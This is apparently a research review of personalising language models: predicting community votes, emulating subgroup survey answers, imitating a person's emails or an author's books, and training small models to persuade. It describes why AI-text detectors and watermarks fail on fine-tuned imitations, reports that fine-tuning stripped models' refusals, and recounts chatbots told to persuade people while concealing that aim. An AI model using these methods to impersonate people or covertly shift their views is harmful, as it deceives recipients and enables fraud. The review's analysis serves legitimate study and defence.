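| Predict how the votes divided among the replies | Rank correlation of 0.17 (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | Grok-4 |
| Identify the community from the replies and their vote shares | 84% correct | GPT-4o |
| Write a reply that suits the community | Highest rating from three AI judges | DeepSeek-R1 |

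Random guessing would pick the favourite reply about 25% of the time, so 40% is a modest success. The 84% is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4o was mostly recognising the topic. It kept 92% of its accuracy when the researchers removed the vote shares. Models did better when they could read a community's conversations instead of a short profile, and worse on communities with few subscribers. Small communities therefore have the most to gain from their own model, but they also have the least data to train one.

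### Separate models or one pooled model

Goyal and colleagues tested whether one model trained on fifteen Reddit communities could learn what users upvote as well as fifteen models trained on one community each. They made this comparison for four classifiers. Logistic regression and XGBoost are statistical methods that use measured features of a comment, such as its politeness and readability. BERT and ModernBERT are language models designed to analyse text instead of writing it.

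| Classifier | One model for all 15 subreddits (AUROC) | A separate model for each (average AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| XGBoost | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| BERT | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Separate training did better in every comparison, and Goyal and colleagues take this as evidence that a single idea of quality cannot serve all communities. For the three stronger pooled classifiers, though, the advantage was only 0.01, which could be due to chance. Still, each separate model was trained on about 4,000 comments and the pooled model on about 60,000, so a community's own comments were at least as useful as a collection fifteen times larger.

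Pooling data from different forums has a drawback, because the same trait can make a comment more popular in one forum and less popular in another. Polite and supportive language was the strongest predictor of popularity in the advice forums, but it predicted slightly lower popularity in the gaming, science and politics forums. Writing about oneself predicted higher popularity in the advice forums and lower popularity in the science ones.

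Goyal and colleagues did not make this comparison for the models with 4 billion weights. It is unclear whether each subreddit had its own adapter, since the paper describes training on community-specific data but also lists community-specific adapters as future work. The small models' lead over GPT-4o is therefore evidence that training on these forums' votes helps, but not much evidence about whether each forum needs a separate model. The source of the votes does seem to matter, since an older model trained on scores from across Reddit reached only 0.59.

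### Matching a subgroup's survey answers

Votes show what members applaud, which may differ from what they believe. Survey respondents state their beliefs directly, and surveys cover groups that have no forum. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses World Values Survey answers from 2,012 people in Singapore on subjects such as religion, corruption and democracy. The researchers chose 214 questions, grouped respondents by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, singly and in pairs, and kept the 98 subgroups with at least 30 members. A model had to answer as a typical member of a subgroup, and its answer counted as correct if it matched the subgroup's most common answer.

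The researchers fine-tuned seven small models on 50 of the subgroups, such as Buddhist women or men aged 25 to 34. They then tested the models on the other 48, which combined the same traits in new ways, such as Buddhists aged 25 to 34. Average accuracy on these unseen subgroups rose from 45.0% to 62.4%, a gain of 17.4 percentage points, or 39% in relative terms (the paper gives it as "17.4%"). Individual models gained between 2.9 and 36.4 points, and five of the seven scored higher than GPT-4.1, which reached 57.4% without fine-tuning.

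The test subgroups were new to the models, but the 214 questions were the same as in training, and so were many of the people, since a Buddhist woman of 30 belongs to several training subgroups and at least one test subgroup. On 49 questions, every subgroup had the same most common answer. A model could therefore become much more accurate by learning how Singaporeans in general answer each question, without learning anything about older Malays or young Hindus. Tan and colleagues conclude that the models learned to combine the parts of an identity. The accuracy figures are consistent with that, but also with the simpler explanation that the models learned the general pattern of answers.

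Before fine-tuning, the models were best at predicting the answers of young, male, Chinese and Christian Singaporeans. Whether training made this inequality worse depends on the measure. The worst-predicted subgroup's accuracy was on average 24% below the best's before training and 18% below it afterwards. Tan and colleagues also measured how far each predicted answer was from the correct one, as a fraction of the scale. By that measure, the best-predicted subgroup's error was 28% below the worst's before training and about 34% below it afterwards.

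Every subgroup's average error fell, and the gap between subgroups widened only in proportional terms. Among Malays aged 55 to 64, the error fell from 0.313 to 0.215, and among Chinese Singaporeans aged 25 to 34, from 0.239 to 0.145. The difference between these two groups shrank slightly, from 0.074 to 0.070, but the older group's error went from 31% to 48% above the younger group's. Averaged over the seven models, the absolute gap between the best- and worst-predicted subgroups narrowed in all three sets of test combinations. Minorities gained from this training, but proportionally less than the groups the models already predicted well.

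Fine-tuning also removed refusals. Before fine-tuning, the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 gave no usable answer for any subgroup when asked whether homosexuality or a man beating his wife was justifiable, and to what degree. Afterwards, it answered every question. A model must be able to state offensive beliefs to report what a group believes, so this training can undo some of the caution that developers build into general models.

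Lin and Wei suggest that group data could also help predict individuals, because each person belongs to several communities. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on their Reddit data and used it to predict individuals' answers to social surveys. It did better than a model given only a description of the person. They did not compare it with a model trained on the individuals' own earlier answers, so the experiment shows that community data are useful when personal data are missing, but not which is better when both exist.

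### Writing as members write

Fine-tuning a model on a group's survey answers does little to change how it writes. Tan and colleagues also asked their small models for conversational answers and used another AI model as a judge to compare these with GPT-4.1's. Fine-tuning raised the small models' overall win rate by only 1.1 percentage points, and by 2.2 points when the judge considered only whether the answer expressed the subgroup's view.

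One example shows how style can distract from substance. The survey question asked whether the government should have the right to collect information about people without their knowledge. Buddhist women most often answered that it definitely should not. GPT-4.1 and a small Llama model, each responding as a Buddhist woman, answered that it probably should. The AI judge rated the two responses equal on values but picked GPT-4.1 as the winner, praising its use of "wah", "leh" and "lah", expressions typical of colloquial Singaporean English.

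Lin and Wei also found a gap between writing and prediction. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, received by far the highest rating for its replies, yet it picked a community's favourite reply only 32% of the time and identified the community in 29% of cases. These low scores may be partly a technical fault, because the researchers limited answers to 1,024 tokens, which a reasoning model can use up before it reaches a conclusion. The high rating for writing is weak evidence that actual members would accept a reply as written by a fellow member, because the judges were AI models.

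Tan and colleagues warn that their methods could help someone produce targeted propaganda or fake grassroots support within a community. Survey answers alone would give such a person little help with the writing. Forum data are more useful because they contain members' own words and the votes on them. Goyal and colleagues point out that a model that predicts votes can serve as a reward model, which would let developers train a language model to write what a forum upvotes. They also warn that people could exploit knowledge of a community's preferences to make their content more visible. In the Zurich experiment on Reddit, researchers tried to persuade users with a model fine-tuned on one forum's winning arguments.

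### Choosing whose ratings train the model

A group can also shape a model by rating its answers, as OpenAI's contractors did. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender, some openly hostile to women. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants.

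The researchers then used preference optimisation to train seven models of 1 billion to 14 billion weights on one group's ratings at a time. The groups in each comparison supplied equal numbers of ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 1.

| Groups whose ratings trained the models | Quality scored | Difference (first group minus second) |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
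| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White and Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences are statistically significant and, according to Ali and colleagues, consistent across the seven models, but they are small. GPT-4o-mini labeled each answer as emotionally aware or not, so the difference of 0.049 means about five more emotionally aware answers per hundred. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's.

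There is also no evidence that any group got a model it liked better, because GPT-4o-mini judged all the models by one standard and the groups did not compare the results themselves. Black and conservative participants saw more emotional awareness in the original answers than white and liberal participants did. A model trained on their ratings might therefore suit them well and still score lower by GPT-4o-mini's standard.

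Training on toxicity ratings from different groups did not significantly change emotional awareness, and training on emotional awareness ratings did not significantly change toxicity. With only two qualities tested, this is weak evidence that group-specific training has no side effects. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on 49 values one at a time and found that training on one value also changed how much a model followed other values.

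### Members who disagree with their group

A group's average, like a population's, can hide disagreement among its members. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within each of their six groups using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, and found values from 0.33 to 0.44. Knowing that someone is a woman or a conservative therefore helps fairly little in predicting how she will rate a particular answer, which weakens the case for fitting models to demographic groups. Subreddits may be more uniform, because people choose to join them and can leave.

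Votes are an imperfect record of what a subreddit's members think. Reddit's data show only the difference between upvotes and downvotes, so a comment with 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes has the same score as one with 100 and 95. Goyal and colleagues used these scores as they were. Lin and Wei estimated the missing counts using the post's overall share of upvotes, then had models predict how support was divided among the replies. The highest rank correlation was 0.17, so even the best model could barely predict which of the less popular replies had more support. Members who read without voting do not appear in the data.

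Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their training target may silence minorities within a subgroup. They rewarded the model only for giving the subgroup's most common answer. On a ten-point scale, just a fifth of the members may have given that answer, but the model would learn to give it every time. They suggest training future models to reproduce the full spread of answers.

Ali and colleagues tested several ways of handling disagreement among raters, using toxicity ratings from all their participants. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for taking the majority's rating of each answer and 0.039 for using only the answers on which all raters agreed. Keeping every rating may have worked better partly because it provided more data, since an answer had about three raters on average. But averaging the ratings reduced toxicity by 0.229, even though it leaves only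 one rating per answer, as a majority vote does. One person's strong objection changes the average but not the majority's rating. Group models may therefore work better when their training data include dissenters' ratings, even if the aim is a single model for the whole group.

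## Copying one person's writing style from emails and books

Few people will compare more than twenty pairs of chatbot answers, but many have sent thousands of emails. These emails show how their author writes, though they don't reveal much about which answers the author would like to read. The author, or anyone else who gets the emails, can train a model on them to draft messages in the author's voice.

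### Turning sent emails into training examples

Supervised fine-tuning needs prompts paired with good answers, and a folder of sent mail contains only the answers. *Panza* (Nicolicioiu, Iofinova et al., 2024) used a general model to write the missing prompts. For each email, the model wrote a short instruction that could have produced it, such as a request to set up a meeting with a colleague on Wednesday. A small model was then trained to turn each instruction back into the original email. The instruction already contains most of the content, so the small model mainly learns how this person would phrase it.

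Panza is an email assistant that can run entirely on its user's computer. The researchers tested it on the archives of nine people, each with between 150 and 742 emails. Four were employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose emails a US regulator made public. The tests used two automatic scores: BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a generated email shares with the one the person actually sent, and MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of generated emails resembles a set of genuine ones. Each model scored between 0.6 and 1.0 on MAUVE against its own author's emails and close to 0 against anyone else's, while the BLEU scores hardly depended on which person's model wrote the email. The models therefore conveyed the content about equally well but wrote in recognisably different styles.

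To find out how little data was enough, the researchers trained models on between 25 and 150 emails from each of seven people. The average BLEU score was 90% of the full-archive score with 25 emails and about equal to it with 75 to 100. MAUVE rose more slowly, so additional emails still improved the style somewhat.

People who knew the authors then read 25 genuine emails and 25 machine-written ones, and judged whether each sounded genuine or machine-written.

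| Who or what wrote the email | Judged suspicious |
|---|---|
| The real author | 24% |
| Model trained on 80% of the author's emails | 28% |
| Model trained on 75 emails | 32% |
| The same general model without this training | 64% |

The judges accepted about two-thirds of the emails from the 75-email models, although they knew that some of the emails came from a computer. The models' result differed from the real authors' by only two emails. The sample was so small that the models' true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 52%. The test is good evidence that the training helped, but it can't establish that the copies were as convincing as the originals. The judges also didn't see the instruction behind each email, which made it harder to notice a reply that missed the point.

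Three members of the Panza team later wrote about the risks in *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh, 2025). They say training takes a few hours on a graphics card that cost about $1,200, while the original Panza paper gives a shorter time, usually under an hour. A compressed version can be trained on Google's free cloud service. The trained model takes about 20 seconds to write a 200-word email on a good laptop.

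### Fine-tuning compared with samples in the prompt

Although pasting some of a person's messages into a general model's prompt is simpler than fine-tuning, it worked much less well in Nicolicioiu and colleagues' tests. The general models wrote sensible emails and picked up personal facts from the samples, but mostly failed to match the author's style. Larger commercial models did similarly badly.

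*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods in live conversation. Its 114 participants exchanged messages for three minutes with either someone they knew or a model posing as that person, then decided whether they had been talking to a human. The models imitated 12 people, and most of the models could search summaries of the person's past conversations.

| Conversation partner | Judged human |
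|---|---|
| The real person | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights), fine-tuned on the full message history | 44% |
| The same model, fine-tuned on 4,000 examples | 35% |
| The same model, fine-tuned on 500 examples | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 25% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 5% |

The prompted models' messages were recognizable as imitations because they sounded too polished and too enthusiastic. The fine-tuned models sometimes changed the subject for no reason, perhaps because real chats often refer to events outside the conversation. Training cost less than $5 in rented computing. The comparison was somewhat unequal, however, because each prompted model was given only one chat of 15 to 38 messages as a style sample, while even the smallest fine-tuned version was trained on 500 examples.

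Fine-tuning and prompting also seem to help with different parts of an imitation. For *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a volunteer contributed ten years of private messages, and seven friends ranked real and imitated answers by how likely they were to be the volunteer's. Fine-tuning helped most with the tone of everyday chat, while retrieving old messages helped most with opinions and preferences. When asked about favourite films, the fine-tuned model gave a short reply that sounded like the volunteer, whereas the retrieval system found a specific liking for *The Lord of the Rings* but expressed it less personally. A combination of the two methods ranked above retrieval alone in 69% of comparisons.

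The friends still ranked the volunteer's real answers first more often than any system's. But five strangers who had read only a basic profile of the volunteer preferred one system's answers to the real ones. An imitation that convinces the public may fail with the people closest to its subject. Those are the people a fraudster impersonating a friend or relative would need to fool.

A more recent experiment tentatively strengthens the case for prompting. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built an imitation of the paper's lead author without any fine-tuning. For every reply, the software gave Gemini 1.5 Pro about 25,000 tokens of relevant old messages, along with an autobiography, a personality test and notes on the author's style. Friends and colleagues then chatted with two partners at once and guessed which was the author. They chose the system over a friend imitating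 the author in 7 of 10 games. When the real author took part, they chose the author over the system in 13 of 20 games. Neither result differs reliably from guessing.

The same researchers had first run the game with only people. Participants correctly distinguished a friend from another friend imitating them in 17 of 30 games, which is also no better than chance. Ten minutes of text may contain too little evidence of who is writing, in which case a model doesn't have to be an especially good mimic to pass.

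All these comparisons used general models from 2024 or early 2025. Newer models may be better at imitating a style from samples, which would reduce the advantage of fine-tuning and make a style even easier to copy.

### Thirty authors and GPT-4o

The largest of these studies used published books. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) wanted evidence for US copyright disputes about whether AI imitations can compete with the books a model learned from. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading master's programmes in creative writing, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. Each writer received 20 excerpts from the author, a description of the author's style and a summary of the new passage's content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini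 1.5 Pro received the same material in a prompt.

The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They bought the ebooks, divided them into passages and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each. Each copy then learned to turn the descriptions back into the author's passages, much as Panza learns to turn instructions back into emails. The researchers left the passages whose content they used in the test out of the training data.

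The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written passage and, with the author's original passage in front of them, the one closer to it in style. No writer judged their own work.

The paper reports the results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than the preferences behind them. Each ratio divides the odds that readers choose the AI passage by the odds that they choose the human one. If p is the share of comparisons that the AI wins, then:

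odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means that the AI won 74% of the time. The table converts all the results in this way.

| Judges and question | AI wins when prompted (odds ratio) | AI wins when fine-tuned (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, closeness to the author's style | 29% (0.16) | 74% (8.16) |
| Writers, quality of writing | 27% (0.13) | 58% (1.87) |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% (1.06) | 80% (16.65) |
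| General readers, quality of writing | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |

Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' verdict on both questions. The general readers had slightly preferred the prompted models' prose, and fine-tuning strengthened that preference. It also gave them a clear preference on style, where they had been evenly divided.

Of the 30 fine-tuned models, 29 won more than half of their comparisons on style, with a median win rate of 83%, and 28 won more than half on quality, with a median of 67%. However, each model contributed only one passage, which readers compared with three human ones. Many readers judged each model's passage, so their opinion of it is fairly certain, but another passage from the same model might have done better or worse. The overall result is therefore much more reliable than the figure for any single author.

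The models also competed against writers imitating authors such as Atwood and Rushdie, so the study doesn't test whether readers would prefer a model's imitation to the author's own work. The writers worked from 20 excerpts, whereas the fine-tuned models learned from everything the author had published. The study shows that a model trained on an author's books can usually imitate a page of that author better than a trained writer can on commission.

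*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, January 2026) is a follow-up that used the same 28 writers and the same design, so it is not an independent replication. It had a smaller group of 131 lay judges. Experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases after prompting and AI writing in 62% after fine-tuning. These headline figures differ from those above mainly because they count the majority verdict of three judges, which magnifies any preference. If three judges each prefer the human passage 73% of the time and decide independently, the majority will prefer it about 82% of the time.

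The follow-up also reports the judges' reasons. Lay judges mostly preferred clear prose that flowed well. One complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for long sentences. A general reader can therefore prefer a less faithful imitation. The experts wrote more about narrative voice and imagery, and they agreed with one another far more often than the lay judges did.

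Chakrabarty and Dhillon also interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them which passages AI had written. Several had lost confidence in their ability to recognise good writing. One worried that they had chosen what was easy to read over what was new. Others came to think that the value of human writing lies in the effort and intention behind it, which a blind comparison of finished passages can't measure.

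### What $81 pays for, and why more text did not help

Copying an author's style cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. This covers fine-tuning at $25 per million tokens and $3 to generate 100,000 words, about the length of a novel. Chakrabarty and colleagues compare the median with the $25,000 their writers would earn for a manuscript of that length, a reduction of 99.7%.

That comparison is between raw text and finished work. Someone still has to plan a book, steer the model from one passage to the next and edit the result into a coherent whole. The $81 also leaves out the price of the ebooks, the labour of preparing them and the enormous cost of training GPT-4o. The readers judged only short passages, so the study doesn't show whether the model can sustain a plot or develop a character. The figure is a good estimate of the cost of obtaining an author's voice from a commercial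 service, but not of the cost of producing a novel.

The cost varies because some authors have written much more than others. At the stated prices, the training sets ranged from roughly 0.9 million to 11 million tokens. But the AI's win rate showed no systematic relationship with the amount of text, and neither did fine-tuning's improvement over prompting (correlation below 0.1).

The most likely reason is that even the smallest set was more than enough. It held perhaps a thousand passages, whereas 75 emails were enough for a plausible Panza model. An author's favourite words and sentence structures recur on almost every page, so after a certain point another book mostly repeats what the model has already learned. A 450-word test also leaves the model little room to use anything else it might have learned from a whole career's writing, such as how the author ends a story.

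The evidence for this explanation is indirect because it compares different authors. Nobody trained one model on half of Atwood's books and another on all of them. Some prolific authors may also be harder to imitate because their style has changed. More text did help in Shi and colleagues' chat experiment, where the models learned from far shorter texts and had to reply to people who knew the person being imitated.

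### Why detectors struggle with personal models

Fine-tuning also removed much of what makes AI text recognisable. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, Pangram, a commercial detector, identified 97% of the prompted models' passages as AI-written, but 3% of the fine-tuned models'. Another detector, GPTZero, identified 91% of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones. Among the signs that disappeared were clichés, which were part of the reason the trained writers disliked the prompted passages.

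Some detectors tend to rate AI imitations of an author as more human than the author's own writing. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, fine-tuned three models of 4 to 14 billion weights on seven classic authors, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain. They tested seven detectors using AUROC, which here is the chance that a detector rates a random AI text as more machine-like than a random human one. On ordinary AI text, the detectors' average ranged from 68% to 87%, depending on the model that wrote it. On the imitations, it ranged from 32% to 49%, below the 50% expected from guessing. One detector scored 9% on one model's imitations, which means it rated the real author's text as more machine-like about nine times in ten.

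Gao and colleagues attribute this to a reversal in the features that detectors use. AI text is usually blander than human text, and detectors treat blandness as a sign of AI. A model trained on one author can exaggerate that author's style, which makes the genuine passage look bland by comparison. Someone who knew that a text was either by Austen or an imitation of her could reverse the detector's verdict, but a person checking an unexpected email doesn't know whether to reverse it.

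Detectors have improved since then. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 4 Carbon and the latest version of Pangram each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Out of 9,687 human texts, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. The texts were essays, news, fiction and similar documents, averaging 751 words. These results are strong evidence against the idea that AI text in general is undetectable, but they reveal little about whether detectors would catch a 40-word email from a model trained to write like its supposed sender.

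Length matters because many detectors give every token a score and average the results. In a short message, a few unusual words can move the average a long way. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derive the number of tokens n that such a detector needs:

n ≥ (1/ρ) · ((z₁σ₀ + z₂σ₁) / (μ₁ − μ₀))²

The gap μ₁ − μ₀ is the difference between the average scores of AI and human tokens, and σ₀ and σ₁ measure how much the scores vary in human and AI text. The numbers z₁ and z₂ depend on how many false alarms and missed detections are acceptable, and ρ corrects for the relation between neighbouring words. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the length of text required. Training a model on someone's emails should narrow the gap, which would make short AI-written messages even harder to detect.

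Janga and Zhan also tested three real detectors on text from general models, with thresholds set to wrongly flag 5% of human passages. The best one caught 59% of AI passages at 200 tokens, 22% at 50 and about 11% at 10. If a mail filter with the same error rates checked 10,000 genuine emails and ten AI-written ones, all 50 tokens long, it would flag about 500 genuine emails and two AI-written ones, so more than 99% of its warnings would be wrong.

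Short machine-generated texts are easier to detect when the detector has trained on the kind of writing being checked. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), detectors trained on academic text reached an AUROC of 97% to 98% with only 125 characters. A company could perhaps train a detector on its director's emails and its own imitations of them, but its success would depend on an attacker's model making similar mistakes. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) found that social media messages are harder to detect when the model is given the conversation it is joining, so an attacker with access to an existing email thread would have a further advantage.

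Watermarking is meant to avoid the problem by marking the text in advance. The developer gives the model a slight statistical preference for certain words, which a test can later look for. Further training weakens this preference. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports that after 1,000 steps of additional training, tests detected 60% to 66% of texts with a new type of watermark and 17% to 19% of texts with an older one. *OpenStamp* (2026) also found that fine-tuning weakened every watermark it tested.

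Training on 75 emails takes only about a hundred steps, so it might do less damage to a watermark. But the model would then write the same kind of text it had just trained on, which appears to be the worst case. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) found that none of the watermarks it tested survived when models were trained on a specialised subject and then answered questions about it. Watermark tests also need a reasonable amount of text, because they gather evidence token by token. An impersonator can avoid watermarks altogether by choosing an open-weight model that never had one.

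### From a convincing voice to a successful fraud

Iofinova and colleagues argue that being able to imitate a person's writing at low cost makes several existing crimes easier. A fraudster who has somebody's emails could write to that person's friends or colleagues in a familiar voice and ask for money. Such emails are available because criminals have published large archives of private correspondence after ransomware attacks. Someone with a grudge could also harm a former partner or colleague by sending rude messages or false confessions in that person's name. Both the person imitated and the recipient of the message would then be victims.

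They add that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, even when the person doing it doesn't intend to. That training offered little protection in 2025 anyway. The team asked five popular models to write four messages that could be used for harassment or fraud, and only Claude 3.5 Haiku refused any. Most of the messages would have been harmless if the person named as the sender had asked for them, so it is hard for a model to identify which requests to refuse.

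Iofinova and colleagues respond to four objections. One is that personalisation may add little, because fraudsters can already write persuasive messages without it. They agree that the size of the effect needs more research, but think the threat is credible enough to act on now, especially since some of their proposed safeguards would also help against ordinary fraud. This justifies precautions that are easy to take, but it does not refute the objection.

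A more practical objection is that digital signatures, which prove cryptographically who sent a message, would solve the problem without any analysis of style. They reply that people have been slow to adopt signatures, and that a malicious acquaintance may have access to the victim's phone or computer. Even so, a signature works as well on a five-word message as on a long one, and no detector does. Signatures would help most against strangers working from stolen emails.

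Other critics say that every technology brings new risks and that defences eventually follow. The team responds that nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so waiting has a downside. They also reject the view that researchers should leave the problem of misuse to others, arguing that researchers are often the first to see what a method will make possible. They want safeguards developed alongside the research and do not propose stopping it.

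The experiments measured something narrower than fraud. Nicolicioiu and colleagues asked whether an email sounded like its supposed author, Shi and colleagues asked whether a chat partner was human, and readers in the book study chose the passage they preferred. No participant had to decide whether to send money, and nobody measured whether a familiar style changed what participants believed. A person may act on a clumsy message because it comes from a friend's hacked account, or ignore a perfect imitation because the friend would never ask for a loan.

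Researchers could measure the effect of a copied style directly by sending people the same harmless request from a supposed acquaintance, written in the acquaintance's style for some and in plain language for others. They would then compare what share of each group complied.

Besides judging how a message sounds, recipients can question the sender. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, participants who asked about current events or their partner's surroundings consistently exposed the models. A model with web access could now answer questions about last night's game, but it would still have trouble describing the room its supposed author was in. Recipients could also bypass the model by calling the real person on a number they already had.

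## Training a small model to persuade: the British experiments of 2024–2025

A model that writes like a particular person isn't necessarily good at changing minds. To make a model more persuasive, developers can measure people's opinions before and after a conversation and train the model to favour the kinds of reply that moved them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this on a very large scale in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and several British and American universities. In their most alarming result, a small open-weight model became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

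### How the experiments worked

Between December 2024 and May 2025 the team ran three experiments in the UK with 76,977 participants, or 42,357 individuals, since some people took part more than once. Each participant received one of 707 political positions, such as that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants rated the position on three scales from 0 to 100, explained their view in writing, and then chatted with one of 19 language models. The model was instructed to persuade them without revealing that aim. A control group chatted about harmless subjects such as cats or working from home. Afterwards everyone rated the position again.

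Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, but the average persuasive conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Talking to the August 2024 GPT-4o raised agreement by 8.8 points, compared with 6.1 points for reading a 200-word message it had written. When the researchers asked again a month later, the gap had nearly closed, with 3.2 points of the conversation's effect and 3.0 points of the message's effect remaining.

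Larger models were more persuasive when their post-training was the same. Each tenfold increase in the computing used for the original training added about 1.8 points. But the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, even though they were probably the same size. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's post-training. If post-training can matter that much, it might let someone make up for a small model's size.

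### Copying good conversations and choosing good replies

The researchers tested this on two sizes of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 405 billion weights. They first trained adapters for both on 100,000 ordinary conversations from a public dataset to make a plain chatbot in each size. They then tried two ways of making these chatbots more persuasive, separately and together.

One method was supervised fine-tuning on successful conversations. The researchers discarded the first experiment's conversations with the least persuasive models. For the rest, they predicted each participant's final opinion from the initial opinion, the issue, and characteristics such as age and political views. They kept the quarter of conversations after which participants' opinions had moved furthest beyond the prediction, and used about 9,300 of these as training examples.

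This selection is an imperfect way to find persuasive conversations, because a person's opinion can shift for reasons unrelated to the chatbot's skill. As an invented example, suppose the true persuasiveness of conversations has a standard deviation of 3 points, while participants' total shifts have a standard deviation of 15. The quarter of participants who shifted most would have moved about 19 points more than average, but their conversations would be only about 0.8 points more persuasive than average (1.27 × 3² / 15). With figures like these, a model could copy the selected conversations perfectly and gain very little.

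The other method used a reward model, which learns from unsuccessful conversations as well as successful ones. The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. After each turn of a conversation, the copy had to predict from the text so far how persuasive the whole conversation would be. They also trained it to predict the participant's next message and ratings of the conversation, to discourage it from memorising the training data.

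During a live conversation, Llama wrote 12 drafts of each reply. The reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the draft with the highest score. This technique, called best-of-k selection, does not change Llama's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues used a similar approach to personalise GPT-4o's answers, but their reward functions predicted what a reader would like, not whether the reader's opinion would change.

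If the drafts' persuasiveness and the reward model's scores both follow a bell curve, the average gain from choosing is:

gain = c_k · ρ · s

Here s is the standard deviation of the drafts' true persuasiveness, and ρ is the correlation between that persuasiveness and the reward model's scores. c_k is how far the best of k random draws exceeds the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.63 for 12 drafts and 1.87 for 20. With s = 2 points and ρ = 0.3, choosing among 12 drafts would make a reply about 1 point more persuasive, and choosing among 20 would add another 0.14. The gain from selection therefore depends mainly on how well the reward model predicts people's reactions and how much the drafts differ in persuasiveness.

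### The result for the small model

The table gives the persuasive effect of each version in the second experiment, in points above the control group.

| Model | No persuasion training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 5.93 | 6.72 | 8.97 | 9.07 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights | 7.64 | 7.81 | 9.76 | 9.93 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.55 | not tested | 8.40 | not tested |
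| GPT-4.5 | 11.44 | not tested | 11.50 | not tested |

The reward model raised the small Llama's effect by 3 points, or 51%, which put it level with GPT-4o. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap almost entirely (8.1 to 9.9 for Llama and 7.3 to 9.8 for GPT-4o). Across both sizes of Llama, the reward model added 2.32 points. Supervised fine-tuning, which trained the models to imitate successful conversations, added 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from zero even with almost 20,000 people in the comparison (confidence interval −0.17 to 0.69).

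That comparison may slightly understate what supervised fine-tuning can do. The researchers randomly gave the other Llama models one of eight prompts, seven of which described a persuasion strategy, but did not do this for the models with supervised fine-tuning. In the second experiment, the eight prompts were on average about half a point more persuasive than a bare instruction to persuade. If the fine-tuned models had only the bare instruction, they were at a small disadvantage, but adding half a point to their result would still leave supervised fine-tuning far behind the reward model.

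The reward model helped the developers' own chatbots much less, adding 0.63 points on average over the second and third experiments. The researchers suggest that these chatbots' drafts varied less, which would mean a smaller s in the formula above and less for the reward model to choose from.

### Could a laptop match a frontier model?

In the University of Oxford's announcement of the results, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, Hackenburg said very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". According to the research paper, many small open-weight models can run on a laptop, and people with little computing power could use these training methods to get around the safeguards on large commercial models, for example to promote a radical ideology.

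With GPT-4o's help, the small model was about as persuasive as GPT-4o alone. The 8-billion-weight Llama could run on a good laptop, but the reward model that chose its replies was a fine-tuned GPT-4o on OpenAI's servers. For every message a participant received, the software sent OpenAI the conversation and 12 drafts. Anyone with that access could have asked GPT-4o to write the messages instead, so the experiment doesn't show that a laptop alone is enough to match GPT-4o. Fine-tuning the small model's own weights, unlike adding the reward model, did not reliably make it more persuasive.

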